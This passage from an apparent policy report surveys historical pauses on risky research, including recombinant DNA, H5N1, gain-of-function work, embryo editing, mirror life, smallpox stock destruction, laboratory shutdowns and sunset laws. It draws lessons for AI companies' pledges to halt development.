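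As evidence of safety accumulated, the NIH relaxed the guidelines, and by the mid-1990s most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated. The feared epidemics never came, so the scientists never had to decide what to do if the danger turned out to be real. Grace finds no clear answer to whether they could have halted the field indefinitely if it had. Many of them wanted to get on with their experiments and keep the government out, and some believed on principle that nobody should restrict science.

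Grace also found that scientists tended to see danger in other people's experiments and not in their own. Pollack admitted that he could worry about Berg's work because his own career did not depend on it, and said that a "shade" comes over people's eyes when a problem affects their own research.

### A patent filed during the pause

In November 1974, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic gene-splicing technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Cohen had submitted the invention to the university's licensing office on 24 June, a month before the letter appeared in *Science*.

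The patent application did not break the pause, because it covered experiments that Cohen and Boyer had already published. A legal deadline for filing was also close. But the application looked bad, and a Stanford official noted in February 1975 that colleagues might question the university's motives for seeking a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". Berg knew about the application before Asilomar, though most participants did not, and he worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign papers saying that they were not inventors.

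Cohen said he would not profit personally, and later argued that Stanford could use the patent to promote safety by requiring companies to follow the NIH rules. This was possible in principle, since a patent holder can refuse a licence. But the patent also gave the university a financial interest in seeing the technique widely used.

Commercial pressure grew after the pause, and a breach followed. In early 1977, several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin. According to Yi, Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified, apparently without knowing the difference. His colleagues discovered the mistake on 4 February. They kept working with the resulting clones for about another month, showed that one contained part of the rat insulin gene, and only later destroyed them. The breach became known through rumours. An observer in Boyer's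 laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

The only known violation in this history occurred under written rules, with a funder able to enforce them. By then the reward for finishing first was much larger, and a delay of a few weeks could decide who got it. Detailed rules also make a breach easier to identify, whereas in 1974 there was no list of certified plasmids to check. The rules themselves probably did not make scientists less careful.

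Genentech legally avoided the NIH rules on cloning natural human DNA by having its partners build an artificial insulin gene from chemicals. The company won the race in 1978. The workaround was arguably good for safety, because the rules existed to guard against unknown viruses that natural DNA might contain, and a gene built to a known design had none. But it shows how quickly a company will look for a legal way around a restriction.

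### Four later attempts

Scientists and governments have since tried to stop other kinds of biological research. The table compares four of these attempts with the 1974 pause.

| Research | When it was to end | Who could enforce the halt | What stopping cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | After a meeting early in 1975 | Nobody directly, though the NIH controlled most funding | Months of delay, longer for some virus work | No known breach; guidelines followed |
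| Bird flu transmission, 2012–13 | After 60 days, then with no fixed date | Nobody directly, though governments funded the main groups | About a year's delay | No known breach; new funding rules followed |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | When the US government had a new policy | The US government, for work it paid for | Up to three years' delay | Funding resumed under a review system |
| Heritable genome editing, from 2015 | When it was safe and society broadly agreed | National authorities, under uneven laws | Giving up the chance to be first | One scientist went ahead in 2018 |
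| Mirror life, from 2024 | If strong evidence showed it to be safe | Nobody so far | Giving up a distant research goal | Nobody has built a mirror organism |

In the first three cases, scientists or officials paused work to allow time to write rules, and everyone expected the work to resume. In the last two, scientists asked each other to give up a line of work unless something important changed. An AI company's pledge to halt at a danger threshold would be closer to the last two cases, because the company could not count on resuming.

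### Sixty days that lasted a year

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely passed from one person to another. An American advisory board asked journals to leave out details that could help someone repeat the work.

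On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on work to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on experiments with the strains that already spread between ferrets. They would continue to study viruses found in nature. As in 1974, the leading scientists in a small field signed, the pause covered only some of their work, and they proposed an international meeting.

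The 60 days ran out in March, before governments had agreed on safety conditions, and the researchers extended the pause without a new end date. They ended it in January 2013. By then the advisory board had reversed its position and the two disputed papers had been published. The researchers said that work should resume where governments had settled the conditions, but that scientists in the United States or with American funding should wait for the American rules, which followed within weeks.

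The pause lasted six times as long as promised, without any known breach. But the two groups had finished their main experiments before it began, so it delayed the follow-up work and left the altered viruses in their freezers. The signatories had never promised to give up the research. They used the year to explain it and to let governments write rules, then ended the pause themselves. In August 2013, some of them announced plans for similar experiments on another bird flu, H7N9.

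### A pause imposed by the funder

The US government went further in October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox had been found on the NIH campus. The White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies expected to make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding, from any source, to pause those studies voluntarily.

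According to the NIH's later count, the pause initially stopped 21 projects. The agency then exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, which left 11 on hold. Researchers had argued that some of this work was needed for vaccines and treatments. For instance, MERS does not naturally infect mice, so scientists had to adapt the virus before they could test drugs in them. Each exemption may have been right, but the government both imposed the pause and decided which projects could leave it.

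One exchange during the pause produced a commitment to stop if a numerical threshold was crossed. In 2016 the NIH asked whether EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, was doing research that the pause covered. EcoHealth argued that it was not, and the NIH agreed on the condition that EcoHealth stop the experiments and tell the agency at once if any of its altered bat coronaviruses grew more than ten times as well as the original.

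In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment in which mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. EcoHealth replied that it had described the result in a 2018 progress report and that its measurements did not show the kind of growth specified in the condition. In January 2025, years after the experiment, the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years, citing this and other failures. Although the condition set a numerical threshold, it left room for dispute about what to measure, and the grantee took the measurements itself.

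The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a system for reviewing risky projects before funding them. The system covered few projects, and its reviewers worked in private. The public learned only in 2019, from a report in *Science*, that the reviewers had approved new bird flu work by Fouchier and Kawaoka. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

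The day before, President Donald Trump signed an order that replaced this plan. It required agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until there was a new policy, and to end funding for such work in countries such as China and Iran. Researchers who broke the rules could lose federal money for up to five years. Officials had 120 days to write the policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one. In the meantime the NIH had suspended dozens of studies, *Nature* reported that summer. Researchers were again waiting for rules that would let them resume, as they had for three years from 2014, and they had no reliable date for when the rules would come.

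A funder can enforce a pause much better than a group of colleagues can, but only on the work it pays for. The 2014 pause did not bind companies or foreign laboratories that used their own money.

### He Jiankui goes ahead

In December 2015, scientists at an international summit in Washington considered whether doctors should edit the genes of embryos that would develop into children, who would pass on the changes. The organizers concluded that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" until the method was safe and there was broad agreement in society. They set no date and created no body to decide when these conditions were met.

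He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called *CCR5* to protect the children from HIV. A third child was born the next year. Most scientists condemned the experiment as medically unnecessary and careless, because there were safer ways to prevent infection and the edits had not come out as planned.

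Nothing that had supported the 1974 pause restrained him. He had not signed any promise. He raised money privately, and Chinese investigators found that he had used a forged ethics approval. Being first could have made him famous, and if he waited, someone else might get there first. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some told him not to go ahead, but none raised the alarm publicly. By contrast, Berg had listened when Pollack telephoned him within weeks of hearing about Mertz's experiment.

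The wording of the consensus also helped He Jiankui justify his work. In 2017 a committee of the American national academies said that trials might be acceptable one day under strict conditions, and he claimed that his work met such standards. Almost nobody agreed with him, but he did not need their agreement to proceed.

He Jiankui was punished after he had implanted gene-edited embryos. His university dismissed him in January 2019. In December a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. China's 2003 guidelines had forbidden implanting edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty. A law that took effect in March 2021 made it a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

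These penalties may deter others in China, but they could not undo the births. This is the main weakness of using punishment after the event to enforce a pledge about dangerous technology. If one person can do the damage, a consensus can still fail even when nearly everyone respects it.

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing. They proposed that each country commit to allow no births from such editing for a fixed period, after which it could permit particular uses if it first gave notice and consulted the public. Governments did not adopt the plan. In 2025, scientific societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, while a new American company, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

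### Mirror life

The most recent attempt concerns mirror-image bacteria, which nobody can yet make. The molecules of life have a handedness. Natural proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, and a few biologists hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from them.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognize many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. If mirror bacteria could find enough food, they might spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were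 at least a decade away. They asked that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support attempts to do so.

This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the halt continues unless someone shows that the work is safe. The 1974 pause was to end once scientists had looked into the risks. The scientists also rejected the use of weakened strains, the solution that had rescued the Asilomar meeting, because they did not think it would be safe enough.

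Some of the signatories gave up their own plans. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell with American public funding and stopped. John Glass, who had helped to build a bacterium with a synthetic set of genes, also signed. Their support makes the appeal more convincing than a warning from people with nothing at stake. But they gave up far less than an AI company would by halting a nearly finished model, because a mirror cell was a distant goal and they had other research to turn to.

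Scientists discussed the proposal at meetings in California, Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. These recommendations are not binding. Scientists also disagree about how early research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the signatories want that research to continue. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that makes proteins, would help produce such molecules but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that a mirror organism is still a distant prospect and that restrictions should not block the study of the molecules.

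The scientists made their appeal before anyone was close to building a mirror cell or had investors waiting for a product. The experiments on escalation suggest that this is the right time to make such a promise, though it is also when scientists give up the least by making one. A proposed pledge for AI researchers borrows from the appeal. Whether scientists will keep their promise should become clearer if a mirror cell comes within reach and someone has a profitable use for one.

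## Closed laboratories and virus stocks marked for destruction

The scientists who oppose mirror life want to keep anyone from making a dangerous organism. Smallpox is a harder problem because the United States and Russia already have the virus. Since 1990, the World Health Organization (WHO) and its expert committees have named several dates for destroying the last known stocks. All of those dates have passed, and both countries still have the virus. This is the closest historical match to a dated promise to destroy something dangerous, though WHO could only recommend the dates.

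Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it. It killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century alone, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026). A vaccination campaign ended natural infections in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. From then on, a new outbreak could only start from virus that somebody had kept or made.

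### From 74 laboratories to two

In 1975, 74 laboratories told WHO that they had smallpox virus. Tucker (2009), in *The Smallpox Destruction Debate*, describes how a fatal accident helped reduce that number. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, worked one floor above a laboratory that was growing the virus. She caught smallpox in the summer of 1978 and died that September, the last person known to have died of the disease. Her mother also caught it but survived. The head of the laboratory, Henry Bedson, took his own life.

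An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled up a service duct. Other experts disputed this at the university's trial for breaking safety law, and the court acquitted the university.

Bedson was due to give up his smallpox virus at the end of the year, because WHO wanted as few smallpox laboratories as possible and had refused to make his an official centre. He was trying to finish his experiments before then. A closing date can therefore increase the danger for a while if people rush to finish their work.

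In 1980 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, urged countries to destroy their smallpox virus or send it to one of four approved centres. By 1983 only two laboratories were still authorized to keep it, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and one in Moscow. In 1994 Russia moved its collection to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia, without first getting WHO's approval. When Tucker wrote, the CDC had 451 samples and Vector had 691.

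Most countries gave up little by complying. Smallpox was gone, and a laboratory that sent its samples to Atlanta or Moscow knew they would still exist if anyone needed them. WHO had no power to check, so it had to take each country's word. Some laboratories kept samples by accident. The Independent's *World to be rid of smallpox 'by 2000'* quotes a WHO official on a country that found forgotten stocks "in the deepest part of their laboratory freezer".

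### Four dates that passed

The table draws on Tucker's history and on a report by WHO's staff, WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999).

| Destruction date | Who proposed or set it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1993 | WHO's expert committee, in 1990 | Gene sequencing ran late and scientists objected |
| 30 June 1995 | The same committee, in 1994 | WHO's Executive Board postponed the question |
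| 30 June 1999 | The World Health Assembly, in 1996 | The Assembly allowed research until the end of 2002 |
| End of 2002 | The World Health Assembly, in 1999 | The Assembly extended the research and set no new date |

According to Watanabe's *Poxvirus Research Advances May Stay Stock Destruction*, the first plan was for Russia and the United States to destroy their stocks simultaneously. Neither country would then have been the only one with the virus. But scientists first had to record the DNA sequences of representative strains, and that work fell behind. Some researchers also argued that there was still more to learn from the virus. Even so, all ten members of the expert committee again favoured destruction in September 1994, according to Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*.

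The Assembly's first date for destroying the virus, in 1999, had a serious weakness because destruction required another Assembly vote that year, so doing nothing meant keeping the virus. WHO surveyed its 191 members in 1998, and of the 79 that replied, 74 wanted the virus destroyed, four were undecided and one was against. However, the expert committee was no longer unanimous. Five members wanted the virus destroyed on time, two wanted it destroyed eventually, with a review in five years, and two wanted to keep it.

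By then the United States had changed its position. Ken Alibek, a former Soviet weapons scientist, had told the CIA in 1992 that the Soviet Union had made tons of smallpox virus for weapons and that Vector had taken part. The CIA later found circumstantial evidence of hidden stocks in other countries. In March 1999 an American expert panel at the Institute of Medicine endorsed more work with live virus to develop a safer vaccine and at least two antiviral drugs that worked in different ways. Two months later, under American pressure, the Assembly postponed destruction.

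It is hard to say how far this was a breach of faith. The American government had new worries about terrorism, and a promise that ignored them might have been a bad one. But the most alarming evidence was not new, since Alibek had defected four years before the Assembly agreed on the 1999 date.

India tried to make the next date firmer. The United States wanted an open-ended research programme, but India insisted that work with live virus stop at the end of 2002 unless the Assembly voted to extend it. Reformers often recommend making stopping the default in this way, but it works only if whoever can renew the work is reluctant to do so. It failed in May 2002, a few months after the anthrax letters in the United States, when the Assembly noted that the research was unfinished and extended it.

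The 2002 resolution also replaced the destruction date with a condition. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2002), the Assembly would choose a new date when the research results "allow consensus to be reached". A country that wants to keep the virus can prevent consensus by continuing to disagree.

Later attempts to set a destruction date failed. Third World Network, a campaigning research group, reported that African states proposed 30 June 2010. In 2011 the United States and Russia asked to postpone any discussion of a date for five years, and after two days of argument the Assembly agreed to three, according to Medical Xpress' *WHO puts back decision on smallpox virus samples* (2011). Governments discussed a date again in 2014, 2016 and 2019 without choosing one. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for research, with a review planned for 2029 or sooner, according to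 WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). A letter published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) warned that leaving could weaken the safety of the remaining stocks, because WHO oversees both laboratories. WHO inspectors still visited Atlanta that spring and found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). They had visited Vector the previous November. The United States no longer has a vote in the Assembly, so other countries could set a destruction date over its objections, but they would still have no way to enforce it.

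### The case for keeping the virus and the case against

People who want to keep the smallpox virus argue that the greatest danger comes from undeclared stocks. Destroying the two known collections would not eliminate those, and it would make it harder to develop defences against them. Most people alive today have never been vaccinated against smallpox, and the older vaccines cause rare deaths, so governments are unwilling to vaccinate everyone against a disease that no longer exists. Drugs are needed for people who fall ill before vaccination can begin.

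The research has produced two smallpox drugs. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that American regulators approved the first, tecovirimat, in July 2018. In 2021 they approved the second, brincidofovir, which attacks the virus in a different way. These approvals met the Institute of Medicine's 1999 goal of two drugs, at least in the United States, but did not bring destruction of the virus stocks any closer.

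The reasons for more research had changed by then. In 2018 most of WHO's advisers thought vaccine research no longer needed live virus, beyond the studies already approved. They were divided about diagnostic tests, and most still wanted live virus for drug research. Then mpox, a related disease, spread around the world in 2022, and doctors used smallpox vaccines and drugs against it. WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) adds that some mpox patients who needed long treatment developed resistance to the drug tecovirimat. These are real reasons to continue, but useful research nearly always raises further questions, so a promise to destroy the virus once the research is finished may never have to be kept.

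Those who want the virus destroyed point to Birmingham. The laboratories in Atlanta and Siberia have far better protection, including sealed rooms and suits with their own air supply, but accidents still happen. In 2019 a gas explosion injured a worker at Vector, though not near the virus. Tucker also describes how a scientist with access could smuggle out a tiny sample and grow more. The FBI believes the 2001 anthrax letters came from a researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

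Countries that do not have the virus bear some of this risk but have no control over it. At a WHO meeting in January 2024, Thailand repeated that it wanted the stocks destroyed. Until then, it said, poorer countries should get the new vaccines and drugs cheaply, and the states that wanted to keep the virus should pay, according to WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024). Such a charge would put a price on postponing destruction, which has so far been free.

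### Destroying a virus whose recipe is public

The smallpox virus has a genome of about 186,000 DNA letters. The expert committee wanted scientists to sequence it before anyone destroyed the virus, partly so that investigators could identify the source of a future outbreak. Complete sequences were public by the mid-1990s. This made destruction easier to accept, because researchers would keep the genetic information, but also less final, because someone might later use that information to recreate the virus.

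At first this hardly mattered, because nobody could turn the sequence back into a virus. In 2008 an American institute built a bacterial genome more than three times as long as smallpox's. Then Canadian scientists made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA they ordered from a company. They told WHO's advisers in 2016 and published the work in January 2018. WHO now accepts that a laboratory could create smallpox virus from public information.

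Scientists had sequenced the smallpox virus by 1996, and destroying it on any of the four dates would have left the sequence in the scientific literature. *Smallpox eradication*, a commentary by the campaign group People's Health Movement, wrongly states that nobody had sequenced the virus by then, and calls it ironic that this risk would not exist if governments had destroyed the virus in 1996.

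WHO never planned to destroy all smallpox material. In 1999 even the committee members who wanted to destroy the live virus agreed to keep copies of its DNA in both laboratories, along with killed virus for use in tests. They noted that many other laboratories had preserved tissue from which scientists could recover fragments of the DNA. WHO forbids anyone outside Atlanta and Vector to have more than 20% of the genome, but Tucker points out that it cannot enforce this limit. Old graves are another source of viral DNA. Gavi's *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?* (2026) describes smallpox DNA from two people buried in Chile about 500 years ago, but stresses that bringing the virus back would take deliberate laboratory work.

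Both sides cite the possibility of synthesizing the virus. Those who want to keep it say destroying it has become pointless, because an attacker could make more. Their opponents reply that destruction would let governments treat any later possession as a crime, which is difficult while two powerful countries keep their own stocks.

The American health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, argued for keeping the virus in a 2011 article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. She called destruction "merely a symbolic act", partly because someone could already make the virus from its published sequence. She also called it "an irrevocable action". These claims are hard to reconcile, because if an attacker can rebuild the virus, so can a government laboratory that needs it for research, and then destroying it is not irrevocable.

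Destroying the stocks would still end the risk of an accident or theft at the two laboratories, and anyone who wanted the virus would have to make it. In the earlier calculation, destroying a project kept it stopped as long as rebuilding cost more than the owner would gain. Synthesis has lowered that cost, so destruction now gives less protection against a government that changes its mind. Deleting an AI model would give similarly limited protection if the company kept the data and code to train it again.

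Outsiders would also struggle to confirm the destruction because, as with South Africa's bacteria, one hidden vial would be enough to regrow the stock. In 1999 WHO's advisers suggested that heads of state, rather than health officials, sign the certificates of destruction. This would have made a lie more politically damaging, but an honest president could still sign a false certificate if someone in a laboratory had kept a vial. President Nixon, for example, ordered US toxin stocks destroyed, but the CIA kept some shellfish toxin.

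Governments have destroyed some smallpox material in front of witnesses. South Africa destroyed its stored pieces of the virus's DNA in January 2014. That June, 16 forgotten vials turned up on the NIH campus, and six of them contained live virus. The CDC destroyed them in February 2015, after months of delay because WHO was busy with Ebola and had no suitable witness to spare. Nobody had claimed the vials or depended on them for research, yet scientists first sequenced the virus in all six.

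### The Army laboratory that lost its permission

Closing a laboratory can be much quicker. In July 2019 the CDC ordered the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick to stop working with the most dangerous germs, including Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause plague. American laboratories must register with the government before they can keep or study such germs, and the CDC suspended the institute's registration.

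The trouble had begun in May 2018, when flooding from a storm damaged the steam plant that sterilized the institute's waste water. The Army replaced the plant with a chemical system, in which CDC inspectors found mechanical problems and leaks. They also found that staff had not always followed containment rules and that some had not kept up their training. The Army said nothing dangerous had escaped from the laboratory.

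The institute needed the CDC's approval to reopen, but it kept the germs in its freezers while it waited. The CDC let it resume some experiments in November 2019 and restored its full registration at the end of March 2020, about eight months after the suspension.

The Army had worked for years under rules that let another agency halt its research if containment failed, and those rules served as a commitment even though the Army had made no special promise to stop. The trigger was vague, since inspectors had to judge whether the precautions were good enough. That mattered less than it would in a voluntary pledge, because the inspectors did not work for the laboratory and would not lose their own research by closing it. A regulator that licensed the training of frontier models would have a similar power.

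The same institute had once stopped most of its research on its own. Its commander ordered the suspension in February 2009 after staff found vials that were not in the inventory. A months-long count found more than 9,000 unlisted vials among some 70,000. The suspension shows that an organization can be willing to halt its own work when the halt is short and it can fix the problem. The count also shows that a laboratory may not know everything it would have to destroy.

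### The NIH closes its own facility

The NIH runs another high-security laboratory at Fort Detrick, the Integrated Research Facility, where scientists studied Ebola, Lassa fever and other deadly diseases. On 29 April 2025 its staff learned that they had to stop all experiments by 5 p.m. that day. The Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, called this a "safety stand-down" and blamed contract workers, whose conduct it said had damaged the facility's safety culture. News outlets reported that one worker had cut a hole in a colleague's protective suit.

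The facility had 168 employees and contractors. The NIH put its director, Connie Schmaljohn, on leave and let in only the people needed to keep the building and its contents safe. *Wired* reported that Homeland Security officers padlocked freezers in the most secure laboratories. The samples therefore survived, and the stand-down was formally a suspension, however long it lasted.

The NIH gave no date for reopening when it announced the closure. The Army institute had known what to repair because the CDC had inspected it and listed the faults. At the NIH facility, the organization that ordered the stop also owned the laboratory and would judge when it was safe. That made the closure easy to order, but it gave outsiders little evidence of whether safety was the only reason or when work would resume.

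### A virus hunt called off

In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) announced DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million project to look for unknown viruses in wild animals. Washington State University would lead it, with partners in up to twelve countries. They planned to collect more than 800,000 samples, in which they expected to find thousands of new viruses, and then to work out which ones might infect people. Supporters hoped this would give the world a head start on vaccines and show where outbreaks were likely.

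Critics saw two dangers. The first was an accident, in which a field worker caught a virus from a bat in a remote cave and carried it to a city, or a virus escaped from the laboratory that received the sample. The second was misuse of the published results, which could not be locked up again as frozen samples could. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that anyone able to synthesize a virus could learn which one to make from a public list of those most likely to cause a pandemic.

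Esvelt made his case publicly, including to a Senate committee in 2022. Officials in the Biden White House had also warned about the project from early on, and Republican senators questioned it. USAID ended DEEP VZN in 2023, less than two years into its five-year term. The agency said it had reconsidered its priorities and the risks of such work. *The BMJ* reported the decision that September.

This is a rare case of an organization abandoning a project because of dangers that had not yet occurred. USAID had not committed to stopping in advance, since it had never said what would make it give the project up. It lost little by stopping, because it had many other health programmes and the project's scientists did not control its budget. Stopping early also avoided the problem that smallpox still presents, because the list Esvelt feared was never made.

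### Who could refuse

Orders from outsiders don't fully explain which stops hold. The 2019 closure did come from an outsider, since the CDC held the Army institute's registration. But the NIH shut its own facility, and USAID cancelled its own project under pressure from the White House. In both of these cases, the order still came from above the researchers, who could not refuse it.

The United States and Russia could refuse to destroy their smallpox virus. Both were members of WHO throughout the four missed destruction dates, but WHO could not suspend their laboratories' registration or withhold their budgets. From 1999 onwards, American opposition did much to preserve the virus. Some delays had other causes. The first date slipped because of late sequencing and objections from scientists, and The Independent reports that in 1996 the United States wanted to destroy the virus sooner but gave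 way to countries that wanted more research. In 2011, according to Dawn, the European Union, Canada and China were among the backers of the American and Russian request for more time, while about 20 countries demanded immediate destruction.

The closures also required less of the laboratories than destroying their stocks would have. The Army only had to leave its Ebola samples in the freezer until it had fixed the waste system. It would have had far more reason to fight an order to destroy the whole collection. Part of the difference between Fort Detrick and smallpox is therefore due to how much had to be given up, not to who gave the order. The CDC closed another agency's laboratory within weeks of an inspection, but it has kept its own smallpox virus for more than thirty years after the first date set for destroying it.

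## Statistics on sunset laws and voluntary industry pledges

India tried to make smallpox research stop unless governments voted to extend it, but that is only one case. American states have applied the same rule to more than a thousand agencies since 1976, which is enough to calculate how often stopping by default works. There are also statistics on industry pledges to behave better that carry no penalty if broken.

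### How a sunset clause reverses the default

An ordinary law stays in force until somebody repeals it. In the American federal system, repeal normally takes the House, the Senate and the president, so any one of them can block it. A sunset clause ends the law on a set date unless all three agree to renew it, so any one of them can end the law by refusing.

A sunset clause does not bind the legislature, which can renew the programme. The clause may also help programmes to start. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses*, cite earlier research suggesting that bills with an end date are more likely to pass. The non-binding limits in the betting experiments similarly encouraged people to start but did little to make them stop.

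Work may continue after a sunset law's end date. In Colorado, an agency whose renewal fails enters a one-year wind-up period, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*.

### How many agencies ended

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 35 states had one by early 1982. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) surveyed all 35 for Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the laws. The states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies and ended almost one in five. Later counts vary widely.

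| Where and when | Reviews | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 states, 1976–81 | Nearly 1,500 | Almost one in five | Almost 20% |
| 11 states, 2005–14 | 505 | 104 | 21% |
| The same states without Ohio | 231 | 25 | 11% |
| Texas, since 1977 | 603 | 42, plus 54 whose work moved elsewhere | 7%, or 16% with the transfers |
| South Carolina, over 20 years | 117 | 2 | 2% |

The 11-state figures come from Baugus and Bose (2015), *Sunset Legislation in the States*. Ohio raises the average because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Four of the eleven states ended nothing. The Texas figures come from the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. The South Carolina figures come from the Center for Effective Government, which adds that the state's auditors had recommended ending 15 bodies, of which legislators ended two minor ones.

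Even these rates exaggerate how much activity stopped. When Mississippi scheduled sixteen agencies for review in 1980, it found only one still functioning. In Texas, legislators let the Lottery Commission expire in 2025 but moved the lottery to another department. The Texas Comptroller recalls that when a bill to renew the state's transportation department failed in 2009, the legislature held a special session to save the department. Nobody had seriously intended to leave Texas without a highway department, so the threat to close it was not credible.

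Most of the easy terminations seem to have come early. Daniels reports in *Termination, Innovation and the American States* that 271 bodies were ended in the first six years and 325 by January 1989. The rate therefore fell from about 45 a year to roughly eight.

Agencies often survived with help from the people they regulated. Many were professional licensing boards, and licensing keeps competitors out. Officials told Stephens that pressure from professional associations was the main reason legislators rejected reviewers' advice. In most states, 25 people or fewer came to a typical public hearing, and a third of the officials said they heard only from the licensed professionals. Customers might have paid less without the board, but each had too little at stake to attend.

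Reviews also took a lot of work, costing nearly $12,000 on average and requiring a median of 500 staff hours, according to Stephens. Alabama tried to review too many agencies at once, and in 1977 confusion over when to review them led its House to vote on more than 200 in three hours. North Carolina dropped automatic termination in 1981, and Mississippi's sunset law ended in 1984, according to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*. Baugus and Bose counted five states that had repealed their laws by 2014, and other states hardly used theirs.

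Supporters answer that closing agencies was never the aim. Stephens called the number of terminations "the wrong yardstick", since states had also changed about a third of the agencies they reviewed, and in a third of the states, agencies had made improvements before a review. The Texas commission reports savings of $17 for every dollar it has received since 1985. But the commission has an interest in reporting large savings, and Baugus and Bose cite a dissertation by Jonathan Waller that found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. The threat of closure may well improve an agency, but the number of terminations is the right measure for judging a promise to halt a dangerous project.

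### Four federal laws that reached their end dates

Congress never adopted a general sunset law, although members introduced more than 70 bills proposing one in the mid-1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Congress does write end dates into individual laws.

The federal ban on assault weapons took effect in September 1994 with a ten-year limit. It prohibited the manufacture of certain semi-automatic guns and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. President George W. Bush said he would sign a renewal, and in March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach one to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The National Rifle Association then turned against the bill, which failed by 90 votes to 8. House leaders never held a vote on renewal, so the ban expired that September, whereas a law with no time limit would have stayed in force through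 the same deadlock.

The independent counsel statute of 1978 let a panel of judges appoint a prosecutor to investigate senior officials. Congress renewed it twice, let it lapse in 1992 and revived it in 1994. By 1999 both parties had suffered from it, the Republicans in the Iran-Contra investigation and the Democrats in Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Bill Clinton. Starr told Congress not to renew it, and it expired that June. Investigations already under way could continue, and one lasted until 2006.

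Surveillance powers have lasted longer. After the September 2001 attacks, the USA PATRIOT Act expanded the government's power to obtain business records and to keep monitoring suspects who changed telephones. Those provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, along with a related one that Congress added in 2004. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions, some for only a few weeks or months. The provisions lapsed for a day in 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Congress then restored them with new limits.

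They expired again on 15 March 2020, and Congress did not bring them back. President Donald Trump, who believed that the FBI had abused its surveillance powers against his 2016 campaign, had threatened to veto a renewal. The National Security Agency had already shut down its telephone records programme, so the lapse affected it less. Agents could still use the expired powers in any investigation that had begun before the deadline.

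Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an end date and renewed it repeatedly. In 2026, renewal stalled over whether agents should need a warrant to search the collected messages for Americans' communications. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that a compromise seemed possible until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who normally supported the law refused to renew it while he held the job, and it lapsed on 12 June.

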